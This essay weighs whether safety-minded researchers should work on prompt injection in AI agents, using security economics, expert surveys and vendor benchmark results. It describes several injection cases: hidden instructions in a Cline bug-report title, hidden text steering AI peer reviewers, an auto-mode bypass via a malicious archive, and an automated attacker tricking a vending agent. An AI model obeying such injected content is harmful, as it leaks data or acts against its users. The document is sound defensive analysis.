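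The claim that vendors ignore injection is too strong. In August 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying that most people developing agents seemed to be "just pretending" the problem wasn't there. That is hard to reconcile with the money OpenAI and Anthropic have since put into the problem and the improvement in recent models. Rehberger's argument can still hold, because a vendor can improve its defences every year while extending its agents' powers faster than those defences justify. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code plans in August 2026, after publishing tests of its safety. Whether that was reasonable or an example of normalised deviance depends on how much the tests prove.

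Another, less alarming explanation for the lack of disasters is that criminals have easier ways to make money, as several specialists said in 2025.

### What specialists expected in 2025

Jagielski (2025), in *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll*, asked 22 people at a large machine learning conference for the worst outcome they expected from prompt injection that year. Most of them worked on the security or privacy of machine learning. Nine were at Google, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI, and nearly all the others were at universities. People could give more than one answer, and Jagielski called the poll very informal.

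| Expected outcome | People |
|---|---|
| A coding agent writes or installs malicious code | 11 or 12 |
| An agent leaks private data | 11 or 12 |
| Injections sway people's purchases or opinions on a large scale | 5 |
| Injections won't do much harm in 2025 | 5 |
| An agent or trading system loses money directly | 3 |
| An attack on self-driving cars, perhaps not until 2026 | 1 |

The counts for the two most popular answers are uncertain because the number in each of Jagielski's headings differs by one from the number of names he lists. Jagielski was among those most worried about malicious code, because programmers already trusted agents to install software and download files. Others thought this risk was overstated, partly because coding agents usually work within a single trusted codebase.

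Some of these fears have since come true. In March 2026 Willison described Adnan Khan's attack on the coding tool Cline. Its developers had an AI agent sort incoming bug reports, and the agent could run commands. A stranger could hide instructions in a report's title and, through further steps, compromise the versions of Cline that customers install. As for influence, Search Engine Journal reports that academic preprints were found in July 2025 with hidden text telling AI reviewers to write only positive reviews.

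But the poll only weakly supports the idea that injection is a catastrophic risk. Yiming Zhang of Carnegie Mellon University gave the most precise forecast, guessing that the damage by the end of 2025 would be under $10 million, because people wouldn't give agents enough access to do serious harm. Javier Rando of ETH Zurich expected criminals to find other attacks more profitable for less effort. Juliette Pluto of Google DeepMind was not very worried about indirect injection compared with other risks from AI. These respondents know the subject well, and some of them work for vendors. But Jagielski asked only about the rest of one year, so someone who worries about agents running large parts of a company in 2030 could agree with all these forecasts.

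Only one respondent mentioned defences, and Jagielski inferred that the others didn't expect anyone to solve the problem that year. He also suggested that they left defences out because the worst incident will probably not happen to the best-defended system. If one company solved prompt injection and kept the solution to itself, attackers would do their worst damage elsewhere. He concluded that security improvements that help everybody are "way better" than those that help only one company. This argument supports outside work better than the forecasts do, because a vendor profits mainly from protecting its own customers.

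### Whether motive changes how people test

A vendor's security team needs evidence that a product is good enough to release. A safety researcher worried about rare, severe failures wants to know the worst that could happen, however unusual the circumstances. The two might choose different attacks, stop testing at different points and count different things as failures. If so, safety researchers could find problems that vendors miss, even when both are equally skilled.

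The evidence for this is a few cases, none of which separates the effect of motive from other factors. One of the more useful is Anthropic's testing of auto mode, which Willison followed in August 2026. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack Claude Code in 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and so could not prepare for. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models. This was a serious test, but Willison still wanted more independent confirmation. He also described an attack through a malicious software package that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop.

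Even a perfect score doesn't rule out rare successful attacks. If attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time, about one in twenty tests of 720 independent attempts would still record no successes. The uncertainty is probably larger, because repeated attempts at the same scenario are not independent. A customer choosing between products can ignore a 0.4% success rate, but it matters much more if an attacker can try thousands of times and needs to succeed only once.

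Less than three weeks after Willison wrote about the test, Rehberger published an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. Claude Code downloaded an archive and ran code that loaded a malicious file from it. In a few runs, Claude noticed the intrusion and tried to shut down the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command. An ordinary attack success rate would not show that the safeguard had stopped Claude from ending the attack.

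A reader then pointed out, and Willison agreed, that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed malicious instructions from the website. Rehberger had found a serious failure outside what the test measured, as the argument from motive would predict, so his finding doesn't refute the result of 0 out of 720. However, he is a security researcher, and nothing suggests that he was thinking about large-scale risk from AI. The episode is therefore better evidence for the value of independent attackers than for the value of altruistic ones.

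In a more relevant project, Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, tried to train a system to avoid producing text in which someone gets hurt, with extremely high reliability. It reported that it had fallen well short. After the paper was published, a Redwood researcher kept attacking the system's classifier and found a blatant failure in about 40 minutes. The classifier gave a passage describing a man's eyes exploding a 0.10% chance of being injurious. A company with a product to launch might not have set such a strict standard or publicised the failure. But this too is a single case, and it was about violent text, not hijacked agents.

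Academics, like vendors, want their defences to score well, because they need them to work in order to publish them. O'Gara cites a 2020 paper in which Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences from leading academic conferences, although the researchers who built them had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues were also academics, but they had a professional reason to break the defences, since a successful attack makes a good paper. How carefully someone tests a defence may depend more on whether they gain from finding a failure than on how much they care about catastrophe. Vendors can create that incentive by paying outsiders for the flaws they find.

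### From an important problem to one more researcher

Even if prompt injection is as important as the people most worried about it believe, another researcher shouldn't necessarily work on it, because tractability and neglectedness matter too. O'Gara recognised this in 2023, when he wrote that he had deliberately avoided claiming that robustness was the best altruistic option for any particular person.

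If, as he says, thousands of papers mostly produced defences that attackers soon broke, one more paper may achieve very little, however much the problem matters. He could answer that many of those papers studied artificial attacks on image classifiers, and that language models had received much less attention. That was a good answer in 2023, but it is weaker now that vendors and universities both have teams working on injection. A newcomer would need an idea that those teams are unlikely to pursue soon, or some other benefit from the work, such as skills she could later use on a more neglected problem.

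## The case for working only on what vendors leave out

Companies spend where they expect a return, so a field can be well funded overall while some parts of it get almost nothing. People who hold the middle position think safety-motivated researchers should work only on the neglected parts of prompt injection, typically those where one company would pay for the work and others would get most of the benefit.

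This position largely avoids the replacement argument, because outsiders don't replace vendor spending when they do work that vendors would never have paid for. The worry about faster adoption remains, since customers may use agents more readily once they can tell which ones are safe. Supporters also need a way to predict what vendors will leave out, and they can draw on 25 years of research into the economics of computer security.

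### Why companies underspend on some kinds of security

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson (2001) argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. One of his examples is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so the banks grew careless. American banks spent less on security than European ones but suffered much less fraud.

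These countries differ in other ways too, but the example is a reason not to judge how neglected a problem is by how much is spent on it. A vendor could spend heavily on prompt injection and still spend badly if someone else bears the losses, such as a bank that is responsible for the agents it buys.

Harm can also fall on strangers. In early 2000, attackers took over many ordinary computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. According to Anderson, the economist Hal Varian pointed out that people might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own computers but would hardly spend $1 to stop those computers from attacking Amazon. Prompt injection fits this pattern only in part. An agent that leaks its user's email mainly harms a paying customer, who can complain or leave. If an attacker makes the agent send fraudulent messages to other people, some of the harm falls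 on them rather than on the user or the vendor.

Benefits can also go to strangers. In a longer version of their 2006 review, *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore describe a study of Lojack, a system for preventing car theft. Once enough owners in a city had installed it, car theft fell steeply because the trade in stolen cars had become too dangerous. If a vendor made injection so unreliable that criminals gave up on it, users of rival agents would benefit too, but the vendor couldn't charge them for it.

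Buyers also often can't judge quality. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof. A town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who expect an even chance of either will offer $2,000. At that price nobody sells a good car, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000. Software buyers are in much the same position, and Anderson and Moore add that often even the vendor doesn't know how secure its product is. Buyers therefore have no reason to pay more for security, so vendors have little reason to invest in it.

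Some fixes work only if rivals adopt them together. Anderson and Moore give the example of DNS, the internet's insecure system for looking up addresses. A more secure version, DNSSEC, existed when they wrote, but adopting it did a company little good until many others had done so. SSH, a tool for logging in to remote computers securely, spread much more easily because each company that installed it benefited immediately.

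Finally, a company that expects the first successful product to dominate a market will hurry to release its own. Anderson calls the attitude "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many such markets. A company building a platform also needs outside developers to write software for it, and strict security makes their work harder. Vendors of agents that connect to other companies' tools may be tempted to put off security for the same reasons.

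### Four questions to ask about a subproblem

These findings suggest four questions for anyone who wants to know whether vendors will neglect a particular part of prompt injection:

1. Can people trace the harm to one vendor? If they can't, no vendor will lose many customers over it.
2. Can buyers see the difference between a product that handles the problem well and one that doesn't?
3. Can one vendor fix the problem without help from its rivals?
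4. Does the benefit arrive within a product cycle, before the vendor has replaced the product it paid to improve?

If all four answers are yes, vendors have a strong reason to do the work. The table gives rough answers for an ordinary flaw in one company's agent and for five subproblems that might be neglected.

| Subproblem | Traceable to one vendor? | Visible to buyers? | Fixable by one vendor? | Benefit within a product cycle? |
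|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in one vendor's own agent | Yes | Once someone publishes it | Usually | Yes |
| Protection for open-weight models and small deployers | Often not | Rarely | Partly | Yes |
| Attack figures comparable across vendors | No | No | No | Perhaps |
| Shared incident data | Rarely | No | No | Slowly |
| Standards for marking where content came from | No | No | Only inside its own products | Probably not |
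| Defences with provable guarantees | Yes | Only with expert help | Mostly | Uncertain |

The answers only predict what a profit-seeking vendor would do. Vendors also fund work to please regulators or because their staff care about it, and governments and standards bodies may step in where vendors don't. So researchers need to check who is actually working on each subproblem.

### Open-weight models and small deployers

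Many agents don't come from the company that trained their underlying model. A small business may build an agent on a model it rents from a laboratory, or on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. These businesses, called deployers, may not get the defences that large vendors build for themselves.

VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared what four large companies had published about prompt injection by the spring of 2026. In Anthropic's tests, professional attackers hijacked its Opus 4.8 model in a web browser on 31.5% of attempts without the company's safeguards and 0.5% with them. The lower figure applied to Anthropic's own products, and businesses that used the model through Anthropic's programming interface didn't get those safeguards. Newer models are more resistant, but a deployer may still get less protection than the 0.5% figure suggests. VentureBeat advises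 companies to run their own injection tests before releasing an agent. That is sensible for a bank, but a firm with five employees probably can't run such tests well.

If such a firm's agent leaks a customer's data, the customer will blame the firm and may never learn whose model it used. The developer of an open-weight model is even further removed from the damage, since it may not know who is running the model. Anderson and Moore compare some kinds of security to a medieval city in which each family guards its own stretch of wall, so everyone's safety depends on the laziest family. The security of an agent connected to tools from a dozen small companies may similarly depend on the least careful company.

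However, vendors do offer these users some protection. Alongside its open models, Meta offers LlamaFirewall, a set of guardrails that includes one program to detect injections and another to check whether the agent is still doing what its user asked. VentureBeat reports that the two together cut successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks. This is little evidence of how the guardrails would perform against an attacker who has studied them, but it is a large improvement for a deployer that would otherwise have no defence. Laboratories that charge for access to their models could also include better safeguards, and they would have a commercial reason to.

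Governments and researchers are paying attention to open-weight models, but mostly because of dangers other than prompt injection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out priorities that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped to develop. For open-weight models, it calls mainly for ways to stop people from misusing them or retraining them to do harm. That is very hard, because anyone who downloads a model can switch off its external safeguards. Injection should be easier in this respect, since a deployer wants the safeguards to work and wouldn't need to be forced to keep them on. A defence that a small firm could install without retraining the model or hiring a security team would be useful.

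### Attack figures that buyers can compare

VentureBeat found that the four companies each measured injection differently. Anthropic tested its model in four settings, including coding and web browsing, against attackers who adapted to its responses. OpenAI published one score, for GPT-5.5's resistance to known attacks arriving through connectors, which link a model to other services. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, down from 0.998 for an earlier model (higher is better). Google said that its model had become more resistant but gave no number, and Meta reported results for its guardrails, not for a model.

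Anthropic's 31.5% and OpenAI's 0.963 aren't comparable, because Anthropic used much harder attacks, but a hurried buyer might conclude from them that Anthropic's model was much worse. This is close to Akerlof's used-car market, with the added problem that a vendor can look worse because it tested more honestly. Anthropic published its results anyway, including coding tests in which Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor. Either some customers reward openness or the company has other motives, so the economic argument doesn't fully predict what vendors do.

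It also matters who runs the tests. Under the Orange Book scheme, the US government evaluated the security of products it relied on. Under later schemes the vendor paid for the evaluation, and Anderson says this encouraged vendors to look for the most lenient evaluator. He had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations and thought the approach had failed in all of them. Anthropic reduced this problem by having an outside firm test auto mode on scenarios Anthropic hadn't seen, but it still chose and paid the firm.

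Several groups are already working on measurement. One of the tests Anthropic used came from the security company Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and independent benchmarks let outsiders make some comparisons. But vendors haven't agreed to report the same thing. A researcher can design a good common measure, but it may take a regulator or very large customers to make vendors use it.

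If that happened, the work could lead vendors to spend more on defence, which is the opposite of the effect in the replacement argument. A vendor gains little from making its agent safer than a rival's when customers can't tell the difference, but each improvement may win sales once they can. This is probably the most attractive project on the list for someone worried about replacing vendor work.

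### Shared incident data

A shared record of real attacks would show what attackers wrote, what the agents did and what the victims lost. Developers could test defences against those attacks, and insurers could use the record to set prices, which would give companies another reason to improve their security. But Anderson and Moore note that insurers dislike risks that can hit many clients at once, such as a flaw in software that everyone uses. Prompt injection looks like that kind of risk, since copies of a model share their weaknesses.

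A company that reports an incident suffers embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, while its competitors learn from its mistake. Companies therefore have reason to keep such information to themselves.

Some indirect evidence suggests that vendors study deployed systems too little. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five large AI companies and six American universities. They found that the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and paid less attention to problems that arise in deployment. However, their main example of such a problem is bias, and their data end in March 2025, before agents such as Atlas were on sale. The paper also suggests giving outside researchers structured access to deployment data, which standard monitoring tools make increasingly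 practical, although the law would probably have to protect those involved from liability.

More is already being done about incident reporting than vendors' incentives would suggest. The Singapore Consensus, whose contributors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, calls for shared reporting of serious cyber incidents that involve AI. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, started a scheme for sharing anonymised reports of AI incidents in 2024. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators. The theft of a user's emails may well not count as serious, so small injection attacks could go unrecorded even if every company obeyed the law.

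Publishing details can also help attackers. Anderson and Moore describe research on ordinary software which found that publicly disclosing flaws made vendors fix them faster and led to fewer reported flaws over time, but also to more attacks. The tradeoff could be worse for prompt injection, because a vendor may have no complete fix once attackers have read the report.

### Standards for marking where content came from

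David C recommends that an agent's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. The software around the agent then has to identify that person, which is fairly simple for an email from a stranger but harder for a web page, which may combine the publisher's article with advertisements and readers' comments. The website would have to mark each part, and the browser and the agent would have to interpret the marks.

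No vendor can make the rest of the web mark its content. Websites gain little from adding marks until agents use them, and vendors gain little from reading marks until many websites provide them. The same problem held back DNSSEC. A standard would have a better chance if, like SSH, it benefited the first company that adopted it. For example, a business could begin by marking which of its own documents came from outside.

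Labels would not be enough by themselves, because models don't reliably follow them. Ordinary software would have to enforce the rules attached to each label. Even a correct label shows only where text came from, so it would not flag an attacker's message that a trusted colleague unknowingly forwarded.

Companies already cooperate on a related problem. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, publishes a standard for attaching signed records of origin to images and other files. Casper and Mindermann, writing about abusive images, consider standardisation and adoption the main obstacles to such methods. The records help people judge whether a picture is genuine. Adapting the standard to help agents check whether instructions come from an authorised source might be a useful project, but a researcher should first ask the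 coalition's members whether they already plan to do it.

### Defences with provable guarantees

Anderson gives a statistical reason to do more than fix bugs one at a time. Suppose a large program has a million bugs. In a year, a part-time attacker finds one of them, and a government team with far more resources finds 100,000. There is still only a 10% chance that the team has found the attacker's bug. The defender can overcome this disadvantage by finding a single fix for a large class of bugs, or by making the part of the system that security depends on small enough to check completely.

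A guarantee against prompt injection would usually cover the software around the model, since nobody can prove that the model itself will ignore an attacker. For example, the software could make the agent list the actions it needs before it reads any untrusted text, and then block all others. If the user asks for a summary of her email and the list contains only reading and summarising, no message in the mailbox can make the agent send out her tax documents. An attacker could still corrupt the summary. The agent also couldn't carry out a request such as "do whatever my accountant's email asks", because it can't know which actions it needs until it has read the email.

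Vendors have more reason to work on this than on the other subproblems. A vendor could protect its own agent without waiting for its rivals, and would benefit if customers trusted the result. Google researchers have published on such designs, and OpenAI's Lockdown Mode uses a simple form of the idea. But these designs make agents less useful, and customers notice that sooner than they notice that an attack was prevented.

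Delaney and colleagues found few or no company papers in the broader category of safety by design, and didn't expect companies to gain much more incentive to pursue it. Their search ended in July 2024, before most of the recent work on agents. Vendors will probably keep developing restrictions that customers barely notice. Outsiders could work on stronger guarantees, especially on ways to provide them with less loss of usefulness.

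### What experts thought in 2025

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists which kinds of research on AI reliability and security were most worth funding. Of the 515 researchers they invited, 53 rated at least one of 105 research areas. Respondents rated an area's importance and tractability by scoring their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. The first was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to get a figure for promise, with a maximum of 25.

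They scored the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on both questions. Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections ranked 51st. The highest score, 21.25, went to research on forecasting what abilities models will gain as they grow. The table compares injection defence with some related areas.

| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
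| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Evaluating the safety of giving agents tools | 20 | 4.11 | 3.89 | 15.99 | 9 |
| Continuous monitoring, threat detection and incident response | 33 | 3.86 | 3.71 | 14.33 | 7 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 44 | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 45 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 | 12 |
| Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 51 | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 | 4 |
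| Formal verification of AI systems | 54 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 11 |

The rank of injection defence is very uncertain because only four people rated it. If one of them had given it one more point on each question, its score would have been 14.0 and it would have tied for 37th. It also shared its entry with jailbreaks, so respondents could not rate the two separately. The survey closed in March 2025, seven months before OpenAI released Atlas.

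The results for neighbouring areas are more informative. Nine respondents rated agent monitoring and closely agreed that it was important and tractable. Good monitoring could catch a hijacked agent even if nothing had prevented the injection. Security among interacting agents also ranked far higher than injection defence. Respondents disagreed most about verifiable architectures, which are close to provable defences. Methods for identifying AI-generated text and tracing its source, which somewhat resemble content marking, received too few ratings for a score.

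O'Brien and colleagues asked what more money would achieve in each area, not how much money or effort it already received, so their survey did not measure neglectedness. IAPS, the think tank that published the *Expert Survey*, describes several of the leading areas as "undercapitalized relative to risk" on the survey's summary page, but that is the organisation's own judgement. An area ranked 51st could be badly neglected, and one ranked fourth could already have plenty of people working on it.

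### Why a gap may not be worth filling

The most serious objection to the middle position is that a subproblem may lack funding because it is intractable or unimportant. In the survey, for example, access control, defined mainly as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), scored among the highest for importance and among the lowest for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues think areas like this probably need larger programmes lasting several years. One researcher with a small grant might achieve nothing there, even if few others are working on it.

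The four questions can help judge whether this objection applies. If no vendor would profit from solving a problem, its lack of funding is weak evidence that the problem is hopeless. If one vendor could solve it alone and quickly win customers by doing so, but none has, the problem is most likely very difficult. Incentives easily explain the lack of comparable attack figures. The slow progress on provable defences is more worrying, because a vendor with a strong guarantee that barely reduced usefulness would have an excellent product.

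A tractable project can still be unimportant. Comparable figures prevent attacks only if buyers act on them, and a database of incidents helps only if developers consult it. A researcher should be able to say who would use the result and what they would do differently.

Researchers who choose topics by looking for bad incentives may also find that those topics need something other than research. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Anderson likewise thought that problems like the flooding of websites needed regulation more than technology, and Varian proposed making network operators pay for attacks that came from their networks. Incident sharing and content marking may be short of lawyers or people who can negotiate a standard. A machine learning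 researcher without those skills might do more good working on an ordinary defence, even though vendors fund that work too.

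## What vendor funding has achieved so far

How much outside researchers could add to ordinary prompt injection defence depends on how much progress vendors have already made. The best evidence is in vendors' system cards, which report a new model's test results and safeguards. Anthropic's cards show a steep fall in successful attacks between November 2025 and September 2026, but stronger attackers have undone much of the gain in some tests. Companies with similar commercial motives have also had very different results.

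### Falling attack rates on changing tests

According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Rival models did worse, with rates as high as 92%. By July 2026 the figures for Opus 5 were 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% at fifteen. The figures for the two Opus models come from different tests, so the drop from 4.7% to 0.2% does not show that injection became more than twenty times harder in eight months.

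The older figures come from Agent Red Teaming (ART), a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic published two ART charts for Opus 4.5. One covered only indirect injections, and the other added jailbreaks and "direct" injections, in which the user is the attacker. These additions raised the attack success rate for every model. The 63% probably comes from the combined chart. In February 2026 Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 16.5% for Opus 4.5 at a hundred attempts, after counting only indirect attacks and correcting some grading errors. Quoting 63% as the success rate of indirect injection in late 2025 therefore probably overstates it several times over.

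The next model, Opus 4.6, barely improved on ART. Given a hundred attempts, attackers succeeded 14.8% of the time, or 21.7% when the model used extended thinking, which means writing out its reasoning before it acts. Anthropic later retired the benchmark because its newer models scored too close to perfect for ART to be useful for comparing them.

Anthropic replaced it with the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several AI companies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes 28 scenarios in which an agent writes code, operates a computer through its screen or uses other tools. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked against several models, and each tries to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data, deleting files or making a payment. Within fifteen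 attempts, attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. This is the cleanest comparison in the series because both models faced the same attacks.

The benchmark changed again in September, when Anthropic reported results on 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks for the release of its Fable 5.1 model. The rate for Opus 5 at fifteen attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, probably because the new attacks were harder.

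| Reported | Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | ART, probably including jailbreaks and direct attacks | 4.7% at 1 attempt, 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.5 | ART, indirect attacks only, regraded | 16.5% at 100 |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | ART, indirect attacks only, regraded | 14.8% at 100 (21.7% with extended thinking) |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | IPI, 28 scenarios | 0.5% at 1, 5.5% at 15 |
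| July 2026 | Opus 5 | IPI, 28 scenarios | 0.2% at 1, 2.0% at 15 |
| September 2026 | Opus 5 | IPI, 37 scenarios | 0.4% at 1, 3.6% at 10, 4.8% at 15 |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | IPI, 37 scenarios | 0.1% at 1, 0.7% at 10, 1.0% at 15 |

Anthropic's models have clearly become much harder to hijack with the kind of attacks that Gray Swan collects. The size of the improvement since 2025 is unknown because the table has no figure for Opus 4.5 on the newer benchmark.

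### What the rate at fifteen attempts means

The rate at fifteen attempts is the chance that at least one of fifteen attacks works, averaged over the scenarios. If every attempt on Opus 5 had the same independent 0.2% chance of success, this rate would be 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0%, but Anthropic reported 2.0%. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, since even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%. So the attempts are not independent, and an attacker who has failed several times can expect that the next attempt will probably fail too.

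The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that attacks on Opus 5 worked 5.6% of the time in one of the 28 scenarios and never in the other 27. The average success rate for a single attempt would be 0.2%. In the vulnerable scenario, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 58% of the time, for an average of 2.1% over all 28 scenarios, very close to the reported figure. The real pattern is probably less extreme, but the example shows that an agent can be easy to hijack on one task even when the average success rate is low.

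Repeated attacks on other models also succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent. For Opus 4.5, the reported chance of a successful attack was 4.7% with one attempt and 63% with a hundred, whereas independent attempts would have reached 99%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the chance was 3.1% with one attempt and 20.0% with fifteen, whereas independent attempts would have reached 38%.

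Anthropic's breakdown for Fable 5.1 also suggests that the remaining weakness is concentrated. Within fifteen attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and not at all when it used other tools. An attacker who can choose the target will look for the weak spot, so the overall rate of 1.0% may be a poor guide to a particular customer's risk. Researchers may therefore find it more useful to learn why a few scenarios still fail than to lower the average on the rest.

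### The same attacks against different vendors

In July Anthropic also published indirect prompt injection results for its competitors' models. Attacks on the most resistant of these, Meta's Muse Spark, succeeded within fifteen attempts 16.5% of the time, about eight times as often as attacks on Opus 5. A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to succeed than fifteen on Opus 5. Within fifteen attempts, Sol's rate was 20.0%, barely below the 20.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

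OpenAI then published its own results on a nearly identical version of the enlarged benchmark. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a rate of 8.5% within fifteen attempts for Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September, and 27.0% for Sol. The table combines the two companies' figures with one for Fable 5 that The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took from Anthropic's July chart.

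| Model | Company | July test, 15 attempts | September test, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | not yet released | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | not yet released | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% | not given |
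| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% | not given |

The September column is slightly less reliable than the July one, because OpenAI's figures rest on 1,810 attacks and Anthropic's on 1,804. OpenAI also tested Astra with its safeguards on, while Anthropic tested its Claude models without any protection aimed specifically at injection. That difference should favour Astra, so it doesn't explain Anthropic's lead. Among the competitors Anthropic listed in September, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2%, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%.

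Anthropic helped to develop this benchmark, although other AI companies did too, so a second test is useful. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a page that tracks benchmark results, lists attack success rates from May 2026 of 10.7% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 16.6% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, 27.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic again has the lowest rate, but by a smaller margin, and Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did better than two larger American ones. A tracker's summary is weak evidence, but this one makes it less likely that Anthropic leads only because of the particular attacks Gray Swan used.

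The wide differences between these companies' rates are evidence against the simple prediction that a company will solve prompt injection because solving it pays. If commercial motive were enough, the rates should be much closer together. Anthropic may have better techniques, may have prioritized injection earlier, or may employ more people who care about it for non-commercial reasons. The test results can't distinguish between these explanations.

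OpenAI's recent results fit that prediction better. It made almost no progress on this benchmark between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then cut the rate by more than two-thirds with its next flagship. A vendor that is behind can evidently catch up quickly, and outside researchers who spent the summer trying to help OpenAI might have found their work obsolete by September.

The smaller GPT-5.6 models are more worrying. Prompt injections succeeded more than twice as often against Luna as against Sol, though both models are from the same company and generation. Customers who choose Luna to save money may not benefit much from the company's best defences.

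Outside researchers could also study why some vendors do better than others. If one company can already get the rate down to about 1%, working out how and spreading the method may protect more people than inventing another defence. Anthropic has little commercial reason to help its competitors catch up. An outside group could train open models with different methods and test which reproduces Anthropic's lead. This might fail, because the lead may depend on data or computing power that only a large company has.

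### What the money has paid for

The prompt injection sections of the system cards describe the companies' work but not its cost. Readers can still roughly separate work on a vendor's own products from research that improves the underlying models. This difference matters to deployers, who often get only the model improvements.

Anthropic's product work consists mainly of two layers of defense. Probes check whatever a tool returns, such as a web page, and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Auto mode combines these probes with a classifier that checks the model's actions, so an attack has to get past both.

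Anthropic tested these layers in 129 browser scenarios with attacks written by professional attackers, who had ten attempts at each. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5. This result led The Decoder to suggest that Anthropic may have solved injection in browsers. But the older Opus 4.8 had done almost as well with auto mode, failing once in 1,290 attempts. On this test, the product layers could bring the attack success rate close to zero even for a model that was easy to attack.

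Without the safeguards, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5, both with extended thinking. Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, did better still, at 0.93%. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is in the model itself, so a small firm that builds an agent on Opus 5 gets it too. Vendor funding has therefore helped deployers whom vendors might have been expected to neglect, at least those who pay for a recent model.

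OpenAI has funded research on automated attackers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes GPT-Red, an automated attacker like the one OpenAI used on Atlas. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the attacks GPT-Red found. One of them, Fake Chain-of-Thought, worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also let GPT-Red attack Vendy, an agent that ran a vending machine in one of its offices. GPT-Red got Vendy to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order.

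OpenAI scaled up the same training for Astra. It reports that the success rate of indirect injections in its own tests fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra. But OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Astra and to test it. Gray Swan's attacks did not come from GPT-Red, so the fall from 27.0% to 8.5% in their success rate is probably a better guide to how Astra would cope with an unfamiliar attacker.

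Vendors also pay, or at least invite, outsiders to attack their systems. VentureBeat reports that more than 400 external testers spent over 5,000 hours on GPT-5, although not all of that time was spent on prompt injection. Anthropic has run bug bounties, which pay people for the flaws they find, and published the results in earlier system cards. It was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it released the model, so the July figures don't include any bounty results.

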